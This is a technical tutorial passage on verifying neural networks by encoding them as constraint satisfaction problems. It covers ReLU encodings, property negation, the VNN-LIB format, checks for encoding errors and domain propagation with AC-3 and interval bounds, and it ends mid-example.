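# Verifying learned models as constraint satisfaction problems

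## What a constraint satisfaction problem is, and what verification asks of it

Solving a constraint satisfaction problem means choosing a value for each unknown, from that unknown's own set of permitted values, so that the chosen values together meet every condition. Sudoku is one example. Others are rostering nurses and assigning platforms to trains, which Bessiere (2020), in *Constraint Reasoning*, counts among the field's first practical successes.

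A neural network is a function with many numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function fits a set of data. No programmer chose the weights, and no one can tell from reading them how the network will behave on a new input. Verification is the attempt to prove a claim about that behaviour for every input in a stated region, for instance that no slight change to a particular photograph changes the label the network gives it. One can write the network and the opposite of the claim as constraints on a set of unknowns. A program for solving constraint problems, called a solver, then looks for an input that breaks the claim. If the solver can show that no such input exists, the claim holds.

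### Variables, domains and constraints

Formally, a constraint satisfaction problem is a triple (X, D, C). X is a finite set of variables, x₁ to xₙ. D gives each variable its domain, the set of values it may take. C is a set of constraints. The textbook chapter *Constraint Networks* defines each constraint as a pair consisting of a scope (the variables it involves) and a relation (the combinations of values it allows for them). For example, if x and y each have domain {1, 2, 3}, the constraint x < y has scope {x, y} and relation {(1,2), (1,3), (2,3)}. The textbook section *Variables and Constraints* allows a relation to be given as a list, as here, or as a formula, though a full list is usually impossible for variables that range over the real numbers.

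An assignment gives values to some or all of the variables. A solution is an assignment that gives every variable a value from its domain and meets every constraint. A problem with at least one solution is satisfiable (SAT), and a problem with none is unsatisfiable (UNSAT).

Suppose three regions on a map, A, B and C, all border one another, and neighbours must differ in colour. Each region's colour is a variable with domain {red, blue}. The constraints are A ≠ B, B ≠ C and A ≠ C, and each has the relation {(red, blue), (blue, red)} over its own scope. There are 2³ = 8 complete assignments, few enough to check by hand.

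| A | B | C | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | all three |
| red | red | blue | A ≠ B |
| red | blue | red | A ≠ C |
| red | blue | blue | B ≠ C |
| blue | red | red | B ≠ C |
| blue | red | blue | A ≠ C |
| blue | blue | red | A ≠ B |
| blue | blue | blue | all three |

Every row violates at least one constraint, so the problem is UNSAT. Adding green to each domain increases the allowed pairs in each relation from two to six, and the number of complete assignments from 8 to 27. Six of the 27 are solutions, one for each way of giving the three regions different colours, such as A = red, B = blue, C = green.

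The formulation came largely out of computer vision. Montanari (1974), in *Networks of Constraints*, wanted to reduce the searching a program does in a picture. Once the program has found an ear in a picture of a face, for example, the mouth can only be in certain places. He represented a constraint between two variables as the set of pairs it allows, and a constraint on many variables as a network of these pairwise sets. For 20 variables with 1,000 possible values each, which he gave as practical sizes in picture processing, a single table over all the variables needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ bits, while the pairwise tables need roughly 20² × 1,000² = 4 × 10⁸. However, most relations on many variables can't be represented exactly by pairwise constraints on those variables alone.

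Three years later, *Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) brought this and related work into one framework. It described the task in terms still in use: variables, a domain for each, and predicates that the values must satisfy simultaneously. Both papers dealt mainly with constraints on one or two variables. Neural networks need constraints on more variables, because a single neuron adds up many inputs, so verification uses the general definition.

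### Two meanings of "consistent"

The literature uses "consistent" both for assignments and for whole problems, and in neither use does the word promise a solution.

An assignment is consistent if it breaks no constraint on the variables it covers. In the two-colour map, the partial assignment A = red, B = blue is consistent because only A ≠ B applies while C is unassigned, and the two colours differ. But it cannot be extended to C, since red clashes with A and blue clashes with B.

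Dead ends also occur in problems that, unlike that map, have solutions. *Constraint Networks* gives the example of placing four queens on a four-by-four chessboard so that none attacks another. Each column holds one queen, and the variable for a column is its queen's row. Queens in rows 1, 4 and 2 of the first three columns do not attack each other, but together they attack every square in the fourth column. The puzzle still has two solutions, with the queens in rows 2, 4, 1, 3 and in rows 3, 1, 4, 2.

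A whole problem is called consistent when its domains have passed some local check, even though no assignment has been chosen. The best-known check is arc consistency, which requires that, for each value left in a variable's domain and each constraint on that variable, the other variables in the constraint have values that satisfy it. The two-colour map passes. If A is red, B can be blue, which satisfies A ≠ B, and C can be blue, which satisfies A ≠ C. The same reasoning works for every other value of every variable. But B and C cannot both be blue, and arc consistency misses this because it checks one constraint at a time.

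Such a check settles some problems. According to *Consistency Algorithms*, if removing unsupported values leaves some domain empty, there is no solution, and if it leaves every domain with exactly one value, those values are the only solution. If no domain is empty and at least one still has several values, the check doesn't determine whether a solution exists. Bessiere calls an assignment "locally consistent" when it violates no constraint, but on the next pages uses "local consistency" for properties of the whole problem, so readers who move between papers need to check which one is being described.

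### Finite and continuous domains

Listing every complete assignment and checking each one always works for a problem with finite domains, but it is rarely practical. With n variables of d values each, there are dⁿ complete assignments. *Variables and Constraints* calculates that 30 two-valued variables have 1,073,741,824 combinations, and 100 have about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Methods that exploit a problem's structure are often much faster. Still, deciding whether a finite problem has a solution is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

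A solver cannot try every value in a continuous domain, such as the real numbers from −1 to 1, because there are infinitely many. Testing a fine grid of values can miss solutions that lie between the grid points. The solver has to reason about whole sets of values using the formulas that describe them. For example, suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and a constraint requires x + y ≥ 2.1. The sum cannot exceed 2, which rules out all of the infinitely many assignments at once, so the problem is UNSAT.

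This possibility dates from the field's beginnings. Mackworth credits Montanari with observing that the methods don't depend on finite tables and work with any representation of the relations that lets one intersect them and chain them together. However, Bessiere's formal definitions assume finite domains of integers, and *Foundations of Computational Agents* separates methods that work only for finite problems from methods designed for infinite or continuous ones.

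Verification uses three kinds of constraint problem, each with its own family of solvers. In Boolean satisfiability, every variable is true or false, and every constraint is a clause, meaning an "or" of variables and negated variables. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines this logic with arithmetic, so a constraint can be "either x ≤ 0 or y = x + 1". A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) allows only linear equations and inequalities, requires some of its variables to be whole numbers, and usually has a linear objective to minimise or maximise. "SAT" is the usual name for Boolean satisfiability, but it is also the verdict that a problem of any kind has a solution.

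### What a ReLU network computes

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that mostly concern networks using the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged.

The network is made of layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU. In matrix form, a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its input v into ReLU(Wv + b), where the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative.

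A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the mechanics:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

All the weights are 1 or −1 and all the biases are 0. For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −1, the first sum, z₁, is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The second sum, z₂, is 1.5, which passes through unchanged, so y = 1.5. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, both pass through, and y = 2. Where both sums are positive, the output is 2x₁, and where only z₁ is positive, it is x₁ + x₂. The function is piecewise linear, and the signs of z₁ and z₂ determine which linear formula applies. Trained networks have the same structure with many more pieces.

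### Verification as the search for a counterexample

Liu and colleagues state a property in the form "if the input x lies in the set 𝒳, then the output f(x) lies in the set 𝒴". For an image classifier, 𝒳 might contain every image within a distance ε of a given photograph, and 𝒴 every output in which the correct label scores higher than all others. For the small network, let 𝒳 be the square in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the property be y < 2.5.

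A property is a claim about every input in a region. To verify it as a constraint problem, one negates it and checks whether any input in the region satisfies the negation. *Constraint Networks* illustrates this with a party. If Alex comes, Bill comes, and if Chris comes, Alex comes. Chris has arrived, and we want to know whether Bill must be there too. We add the assumption that Bill is not there and check whether all the statements can be true together. They cannot, because if Chris comes, so does Alex, and therefore so does Bill. The enlarged set of statements is UNSAT, so Bill must be at the party.

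We can write the network as a constraint satisfaction problem in the same way. The variables are the inputs x₁ and x₂, the intermediate values z₁, z₂, h₁ and h₂, and the output y. The constraints are the equations of the network, the bounds on the inputs, and the negated property, y ≥ 2.5. How best to write the ReLU depends on the solver. Any solution contains a counterexample, an input in the square whose output breaks the property. If the problem is UNSAT, no such input exists and the property holds throughout the square. The network's developer therefore hopes for UNSAT, although in a timetable or a Sudoku it means failure.

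We can't tell at a glance whether the small network satisfies the property. The value h₁ reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. If both could reach 2 at the same input, y would be 4 and the property would be false.

Some verification papers use different terms from constraint solvers. Liu and colleagues describe a property as "holding" or "violated". When they call a problem "not satisfied", they mean that the property fails, which is the case in which a constraint solver returns SAT. They also allow a third result, "unknown", because some methods replace the network with an approximation that is quicker to analyse and cannot always decide. They call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" when the property holds.

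A SAT verdict is also easier for someone else to confirm than an UNSAT verdict. It comes with an input, and anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. An UNSAT verdict is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

### What testing leaves open

Liu and colleagues describe the traditional way to validate a network as evaluating it on a large collection of inputs and checking whether the outputs are acceptable. Any unacceptable output is a counterexample as valid as one from a solver, but each passing test shows only that the network's output is acceptable for that one input.

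A stricter claim about the same small network is that y < 1.9 everywhere in the square. Sixteen test inputs spaced evenly across the square, with x₁ and x₂ each set to −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75, all satisfy the claim, and the largest output among them is 1.5. But the claim is false, because x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2.

Random testing would probably have exposed this fault. The points where y ≥ 1.9 make up about 2.6 per cent of the square, so a hundred points drawn uniformly at random would include at least one of them about 93 per cent of the time. With two input variables and a fault of that size, testing is quick and worth trying before any solver. The odds get worse with more input variables. If a fault appears only when each of 20 variables lies in the top tenth of its range, a uniform random test has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding it.

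Exhaustive testing can also be infeasible, even when the number of possible inputs is finite. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ different forms, a number with 1,889 digits.

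## Writing the network and the property as constraints

To prove a property for more inputs than anyone could test, one first has to write the network, the input region and the negated property in a form that a solver accepts. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define variables for the network's inputs, hidden units and output, and then list the constraints that a counterexample would satisfy. In order, the steps are:

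1. Create a variable for each input, each weighted sum, each activation (the value that leaves a ReLU) and each output.
2. Give each variable a domain. The input domains come from the region in the property, and the other variables can start with all the real numbers.
3. Write a linear equation for each affine step, meaning each weighted sum with its bias.
4. Write a constraint for each ReLU, linking the weighted sum to the activation.
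5. Add anything the input region requires beyond separate bounds, such as x₁ ≤ x₂.
6. Negate the property and add the result as one more constraint.

### The running example

Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the property is y > −5. A hat marks a neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU. The full problem is:

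- −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
- â = x₁ + x₂
- b̂ = −x₁ − x₂
- a = max(0, â)
- b = max(0, b̂)
- y = −a − b
- y ≤ −5

There are seven variables, and the last constraint is the negated property.

This network is simple enough to check by hand. Since b̂ is always −â, at most one of a and b is positive, and y equals −|x₁ + x₂|. The sum of the inputs is always between −4 and 4, so y is never below −4. The property therefore holds, and the problem is UNSAT. Trained networks are rarely this easy to check, but an example with a known answer is useful for testing whether an encoding is correct.

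Without the two max constraints, everything in the list would be a linear equation or inequality, and linear programming would solve the problem quickly. The ReLUs make the general problem NP-hard, so encodings of a network differ mainly in how they write the ReLU.

### Three ways to write a ReLU

The first way is to use the definition, a = max(0, â). This needs no extra variables and no bounds on â. However, solvers for linear arithmetic have no rule for max, so this form suits solvers built for neural networks. One is Reluplex, which *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes as an SMT solver that handles ReLU constraints directly.

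The second way is to spell out the two cases:

(â ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (â ≥ 0 and a = â)

General SMT solvers accept this. The slide deck *Verification of Neural Networks* gives the same constraint as an if-then-else term and shows how to write a maximum with a smaller "or". For a ReLU, the smaller version requires a ≥ 0, a ≥ â, and either a ≤ 0 or a ≤ â. The first two conditions make a at least as large as both 0 and â, and the third makes it equal to one of them. Neither version needs bounds on â. The number of combinations doubles with every ReLU, although a good solver rules out most of them in bulk.

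The third way replaces the "or" with a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ â
- a ≤ 4z
- a ≤ â + 4(1 − z)

The number 4 appears because â always lies between −4 and 4, the sums of the smallest and the largest inputs respectively. Substituting each value of z shows that the four inequalities amount to a ReLU.

If z = 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 forces a = 0, so the ReLU outputs zero. The second inequality then requires â ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes 0 ≤ â + 4, which is always true here.

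If z = 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ â, which together with a ≥ â forces a = â, so the ReLU passes its input through. The first inequality then requires â ≥ 0, and the third becomes a ≤ 4, which is also always true. When â = 0, both values of z work and give a = 0.

For a neuron whose weighted sum lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the last two inequalities become a ≤ uz and a ≤ â − l(1 − z). Bunel and colleagues take this encoding from work by Tjeng and Tedrake. The encoding turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which fast commercial solvers exist. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

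This encoding needs one integer variable per ReLU and valid bounds on the ReLU's input. Bounds that are too narrow can produce a false proof, while overly wide ones are safe but make it harder for the solver to rule out cases. Suppose someone writes 3 instead of 4 in the running example. The sum â can then be at most 3 when z = 1 and must be at least −3 when z = 0, which excludes the input x₁ = x₂ = 2, where â is 4. The claim y > −3.5 is false at that input, because y = −4, but the solver would return UNSAT and the claim would be accepted as proved.

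### Properties and their negations

The same network constraints can be used to verify many properties. Only the input region and the negated property change, and it is easy to confuse "and" with "or" when negating the property.

An output range is the simplest case. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) use a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed (0 to 50), its speed relative to the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). Its output y, the recommended acceleration, should lie between −3 and 1. A counterexample is an input within those ranges that gives y < −3 or y > 1. Writing "and" instead of "or" by mistake would make every network pass, because no number is both below −3 and above 1.

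Some solvers don't accept strict inequalities; the slide deck lists the verifiers nnenum and Marabou as examples. For these solvers, one can use y ≤ −3 or y ≥ 1 instead. An UNSAT answer still proves the original property, but a SAT answer might give an input whose output is exactly −3 or 1, which the property permits.

Other properties compare outputs with each other. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft (the intruder) and chooses among five pieces of advice, one of which is "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the network's own aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A counterexample is an input in that region for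 which "clear of conflict" beats all four alternatives, so the negated property is a conjunction of four comparisons.

Local robustness works the other way round. Take a photograph of a handwritten 3, and let every pixel vary by up to ε. The property says that the score s₃ stays above the scores of the other nine digits. It fails as soon as any one rival catches up, so the negation is a disjunction:

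s₀ ≥ s₃ or s₁ ≥ s₃ or s₂ ≥ s₃ or s₄ ≥ s₃, and so on up to s₉ ≥ s₃

Joining these conditions with "and" would make the solver look for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 3. It would miss an image that the network classifies as an 8 with 3 in second place. One can also solve nine separate problems instead of one problem with nine alternatives, and the property holds only if all nine are UNSAT.

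Bunel and colleagues avoid the separate problems by adding layers to the network. To verify y > −5, they add a final layer that computes y + 5 and check whether the new output is always positive. For robustness, the new output is the smallest of the nine differences obtained by subtracting each rival's score from s₃. Layers that take a maximum, which are common in image networks, can compute this because the minimum of several numbers is minus the maximum of their negatives. One procedure can then handle any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities, although the conversion doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

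Results use different definitions of robustness, so readers may want to check which one applies. Cordeiro and colleagues call a network robust if changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. A network can meet this definition and still change its label if two scores were already close. It can also keep its label while its scores move far enough to violate the definition.

Monotonicity needs two copies of the network, because it compares two inputs. VNN-COMP 2025 included networks that estimate quantities inside computer systems, such as how many records a database query will match, and part of their specification is that a larger input must give a larger output. To write the property, one gives the second copy its own variables, marked here with a prime, and repeats all the network constraints for them. For the claim that y never decreases as x₁ increases, the negated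 property is:

x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′ and y > y′

The running example fails this test. With x₂ = 0 in both copies, x₁ = 0 gives y = 0 and x₁′ = 1 gives y′ = −1, so the problem is SAT. The method doubles the number of variables and ReLUs. It also works for other properties that compare two runs, such as robustness at every possible input instead of around one photograph. It can also compare an original network with a compressed version of it, using these two networks in place of the two copies.

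### VNN-LIB and ONNX

In practice few people write out the network's equations by hand. Developers save the trained network in the Open Neural Network Exchange format (ONNX), which many machine-learning tools can read and write. A second, separate file contains the input region and the negated property, in a language called VNN-LIB that borrows its syntax from the standard language of SMT solvers. For the running example, the VNN-LIB file could be:

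```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -2))
(assert (<= X_0 2))
(assert (>= X_1 -2))
(assert (<= X_1 2))
(assert (<= Y_0 -5))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the two inputs, and Y_0 is the output. The operator comes before the things it compares, so the last line means y ≤ −5. The variables â, b̂, a and b are absent because the solver builds them, with their constraints, from the ONNX file.

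The file describes a counterexample, and the rules that Kaulen and colleagues set out require every verifier in the competition to read it that way. But in the paper by Demarchi and colleagues that presents the VNN-LIB standard, the cruise-control example lists the allowed outputs, −3 ≤ y ≤ 1. A verifier that follows the competition's rule would search for an input that produces a permitted acceleration. It would probably find one at once and report that the property fails.

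Disagreements like this were possible because version 1.0 of the language never had a formal definition. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that different solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. The files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property for a small image classifier takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, so people generate these files with scripts and seldom read them through.

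### Moving constraints into the network

Some properties could not be expressed in a VNN-LIB file, so benchmark designers worked around this by changing the network. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' accounts.

LinearizeNN concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its designers had approximated the controller with a set of simple linear models and wanted to check that the network's output stays within a margin of the linear prediction, so the allowed output range depends on the input. Because of what they call a limitation of VNN-LIB, they added a connection that carries the inputs forward to the output layer and a linear layer that computes the comparison. The VNN-LIB file then only has to bound the outputs of the enlarged network.

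In the benchmark ml4acopf, a network made of matrix multiplications and ReLUs predicts how to run an electricity grid's generators for a given demand. The task is to verify whether its predictions respect physical and operating limits. Checking those limits requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't support, so the designers attached a second component that calculates how badly each limit is broken. The VNN-LIB file then sets a bound on that violation. Any solver for ReLU networks could have handled the prediction network alone, but the combined network also contains trigonometric, quadratic and sigmoid functions.

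In both cases the solver analyses a network that no one deploys. If the added layers contain a mistake, the proof concerns the wrong property, and the short VNN-LIB file will not reveal the mistake. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, make the same complaint about merging two networks into a single ONNX file, which used to be the only way to state monotonicity. They add that a merged file keeps the solver from using results about one copy to analyse the other.

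Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version on 14 December 2025. It has a formal grammar and a formal meaning: given the networks, is there an assignment to the inputs under which all the assertions are true? That settles the question of whether the file describes good or bad behaviour, although the writer still has to negate the property. A file can now declare several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and hidden values inside them. Apart from a first line with the version number and the eight bounds on the inputs, the monotonicity question for the running example becomes:

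```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line "equal-to f" means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The word "real", also new, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though computers round when they run it.

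The grammar lets one assertion combine inputs and outputs, so it can state LinearizeNN's property directly. It doesn't help with ml4acopf, because the only arithmetic operations in the grammar are addition, subtraction and multiplication. Solvers don't have to support the whole language. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* lists the capabilities that each registered verifier reports, so users can search for one that accepts their problem. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that several leading teams had committed to the new version and that VNN-COMP 2026 would use benchmarks written in it.

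### Learned models with finite domains

Some learned models compute with variables that have finite domains, like those in a timetable or a Sudoku, instead of real numbers. Solvers for finite problems can handle these models directly.

In a binarised network, weights and activations are all +1 or −1. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and outputs the sign of the total. Take a neuron with three inputs and weights +1, +1 and −1. Its total is positive exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: the first input is +1, the second is +1, the third is −1. Call the statements A, B and C, and let o mean that the neuron outputs +1. Six clauses describe the neuron completely:

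- not o, or A, or B
- not o, or A, or C
- not o, or B, or C
- o, or not A, or not B
- o, or not A, or not C
- o, or not B, or not C

The first three clauses ensure that at most one of the statements is false when o is true, and the last three ensure that at most one is true when o is false. Together, these clauses fully encode the neuron for a Boolean satisfiability solver. Neurons with hundreds of inputs would need far too many clauses of this kind, so their encodings add variables that count the true statements step by step. VNN-COMP 2025 included traffic-sign classifiers with sign activations and between about 905,000 and 1.7 million parameters.

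Quantised networks store numbers as small integers, often with 8 bits, which allows 256 values. The weighted sums are exact, but the network must scale each sum back down and round it, and this step needs its own constraint. If a neuron divides its sum s by 16 and rounds down to q, the constraint is 16q ≤ s ≤ 16q + 15, with q a whole number. Mixed-integer solvers can handle this constraint, and so can SMT solvers that work on fixed-length strings of bits. These SMT solvers can also represent overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for its 8 bits. The encoding is bigger than the one for real numbers, but it can match the deployed network's arithmetic exactly.

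A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as x ≤ 3, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers at the leaves its trees reach. The input x may be continuous, but the output depends only on which side of each threshold x falls, so there are finitely many cases. The encoding uses a true-or-false variable for each test and each leaf. Its constraints require that every tree reaches exactly one leaf and that the test results match the path to that leaf.

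The encoding also needs constraints that relate different thresholds on the same feature, and these are easy to forget. Suppose the first tree gives 0 if x ≤ 3 and 5 otherwise, the second gives 4 if x ≤ 1 and 1 otherwise, and the property is that the total stays below 8. The only leaves that add up to 8 or more are 5 and 4, which would need x to be both above 3 and at most 1. A solver that treats "x ≤ 3" and "x ≤ 1" as unrelated true-or-false variables will accept that combination and return a false counterexample. Adding the rule that x ≤ 1 implies x ≤ 3 makes the problem UNSAT, which is correct because the true maximum is 6, reached when x is above 3.

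### Encoding errors and how to test for them

Some encoding mistakes are harder to detect than others. A missing constraint may cause the solver to return a false counterexample, which running the real network on that input will expose. A constraint that is too strict or doesn't belong in the problem may cause the solver to return UNSAT, which looks the same as a valid proof. The tests below are quick to run, and most of them give the solver a problem that should be SAT.

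| Error | What happens in the running example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The property is not negated (y > −5) | SAT, for instance at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where y = 0 | Run the network on the returned input and check that the output really breaks the property |
| The input region is empty (x₁ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≤ −2) | UNSAT for every property | Solve the input constraints alone, which should be SAT |
| The inputs have the wrong scale or order | The answer is about a different region | Fix the inputs to a recorded example and compare the solver's output with the network's |
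| A network constraint is too strict | UNSAT for properties that are false | Plant a known violation, such as y ≤ −3, which should be SAT |

Forgetting to negate the property can also produce a false proof. The output of the running example is never above 0, so the claim y > 1 is always false. If someone enters y > 1 without negating it, the solver returns UNSAT, which is usually read as proof that the claim holds. Planting a violation will not catch this mistake if someone writes the planted constraint correctly by hand, so it helps to generate both constraints with the same script.

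If the region is empty, "every input in the region is safe" is vacuously true, because no input exists that could violate it. Swapped bounds can cause this, as can a script that combines conditions no input can meet together. A region can also be far smaller than its author intended. The sample query that Roy and colleagues print for version 1.0 requires each input to be at least 0 and at most 0, which leaves a single point. That is harmless in an illustration of syntax, but in a real file it would reduce the proof to one test. The check on the input constraints would still return SAT, so it is worth also using the solver to find the smallest and largest value of each input.

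Scaling errors come from how data is prepared before it reaches the network. Suppose a network receives a distance d in metres as x = (d − 50)/20. Distances from 0 to 100 metres correspond to x between −2.5 and 2.5. Someone who forgets the conversion and writes 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 has specified distances from 50 to 2,050 metres. The proof would not cover distances below 50 metres, where a collision is most likely.

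Inputs can also end up in the wrong order. The instructions for the verifier NNV, *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, have users specify which dimension of an ONNX input is which when they import it. The standard's own documentation is inconsistent about order. Demarchi and colleagues say they number the entries of a table in "row-major" order, or along each row in turn, but their formula runs down the columns. In a table with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row should be number 1, counting from 0, but the formula makes it number 2. A script that followed the formula would attach bounds to the wrong pixels, and solvers would not report an error because the bounds would still be valid numbers.

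Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes. Daggitt and colleagues built a compiler for a language called Vehicle, in which the user writes "for all inputs" and states the property in its positive form. The compiler negates the property, has the solver search for a counterexample and reverses the answer. The user can also write bounds in metres and include the conversion, and the compiler solves the equations for the bounds on x. The compiler can't handle properties that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", because the solvers only search for a single satisfying assignment.

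The planted violation catches errors in the network constraints. In the running example, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 give y = −3, so y ≤ −3 must be SAT. Suppose someone reverses an inequality in the mixed-integer encoding, writing a ≤ â instead of a ≥ â, and does the same for b. Since a and b cannot be negative, both weighted sums must now be at least 0. They are each other's negatives, so both must be 0. This leaves only the inputs with x₂ = −x₁, all of which give y = 0. The solver correctly returns UNSAT for y ≤ −5, and the input constraints alone still pass their test. But the solver also returns UNSAT for y ≤ −3, which reveals the mistake.

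A planted violation can miss an encoding mistake if it is too mild. If the encoding has 3 where it needs 4, as in the earlier example, the weighted sum can still reach 3, so y ≤ −3 returns SAT and the mistake goes unnoticed. The constraint y ≤ −4 would expose it, because the real network reaches −4 at x₁ = x₂ = 2 and the faulty encoding has no solution there. For a larger network, whose worst output isn't known in advance, the lowest output found in ordinary testing is a good value to plant.

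## Shrinking the domains by propagation

The domains in a newly encoded problem usually contain many values that appear in no solution. Propagation removes such values by applying the constraints one at a time until none of them rules out anything more. This takes little computation compared with searching through assignments, and it sometimes empties a domain, which shows that the problem is UNSAT before any search begins.

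### Arc consistency and AC-3

The two-colour map was arc consistent: every value left in a domain had support on each of its variable's constraints, meaning that the other variables had values to go with it. The best-known algorithm for making a problem arc consistent is AC-3, from Mackworth's 1977 paper. It keeps a list of checks, each pairing a variable with one of its constraints:

1. Take a check off the list and delete every value of the variable that has no support on the constraint.
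2. If the domain is now empty, stop and report UNSAT.
3. If the domain has shrunk but is not empty, look at the variable's other constraints. Neighbouring variables may have lost support there, so put their checks back on the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

Take three variables x, y and z, each with domain {1, 2, 3}, and the constraints x < y and y < z.

| Check | Removed | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
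| x on x < y | 3 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| y on x < y | 1 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| y on y < z | 3 | {1, 2} | {2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| z on y < z | 1 and 2 | {1, 2} | {2} | {3} |
| x on x < y, again | 2 | {1} | {2} | {3} |

AC-3 put the last check back on the list because y had lost the value 3, the only support for x = 2. It solved the problem, which has 27 complete assignments, in five checks. If z had started with the domain {1, 2}, the third check would have removed both remaining values of y, and AC-3 would have reported UNSAT.

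A check returns to the list only when a neighbouring variable loses a value, which can happen at most d times if each domain has d values. Each check on a two-variable constraint compares at most d² pairs of values. With e constraints, the total work therefore grows no faster than e × d³, whereas the number of complete assignments grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Intervals instead of lists

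For a real-valued variable, a solver stores only a lower and an upper bound, and it uses each constraint to tighten them. The corresponding condition, often called bounds consistency, is weaker than arc consistency because it requires support only for the two ends of each interval. If y = x², with x between −2 and 2 and y between 1 and 4, all four ends have support, but the values of x strictly between −1 and 1 have none. The solver keeps those values because an interval cannot have a hole.

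The tightening rules come from interval arithmetic:

- [l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]
- [l, u] − [l′, u′] = [l − u′, u − l′]

For the constraint x = y + z, the solver computes the interval for y + z and intersects it with the current interval for x. It narrows the intervals for y and z in the same way, using y = x − z and z = x − y. Suppose x lies in [0, 10], y in [2, 3] and z in [4, 9]. Then y + z lies in [6, 12], so the interval for x shrinks to [6, 10]. The difference x − y now lies in [3, 8], so the interval for z shrinks to [4, 8]. The interval for y doesn't change.

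A ReLU constraint a = max(0, â) also propagates bounds in both directions. If â lies in [l, u], then a lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). In the other direction, â cannot exceed the upper bound of a. If the lower bound of a is positive, then a = â, so â has the same lower bound.

### What a propagator must do

The procedure that tightens domains for one constraint is a propagator. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, require three things of it:

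- It only shrinks domains and never enlarges them.
- It is monotone: if it starts from smaller domains, it never ends with larger ones.
- It is sound: every solution of its constraint that lay in the old domains also lies in the new ones.

A propagator is sound if it never discards a solution. If every propagator is sound and propagation empties a domain, the problem has no solution. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that rounding errors cannot make a propagator discard a solution.

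Because the propagators are monotone, the final result doesn't depend on the order in which the solver runs them, provided it runs them until nothing changes. Over the real numbers, this may take infinitely many steps. If x = y and x = y/2, with both variables in [−1, 1], the only solution is x = y = 0, but propagation keeps halving the intervals without ever reducing them to a single point. Solvers therefore stop when the gains become small. Stopping early makes the result less precise but still sound, because the remaining domains are merely larger than they could have been.

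### The running example, forwards and backwards

In the running example from Bunel and colleagues, the inputs lie in [−2, 2] and the property is y > −5. Propagating forwards gives:

- â = x₁ + x₂ lies in [−4, 4]
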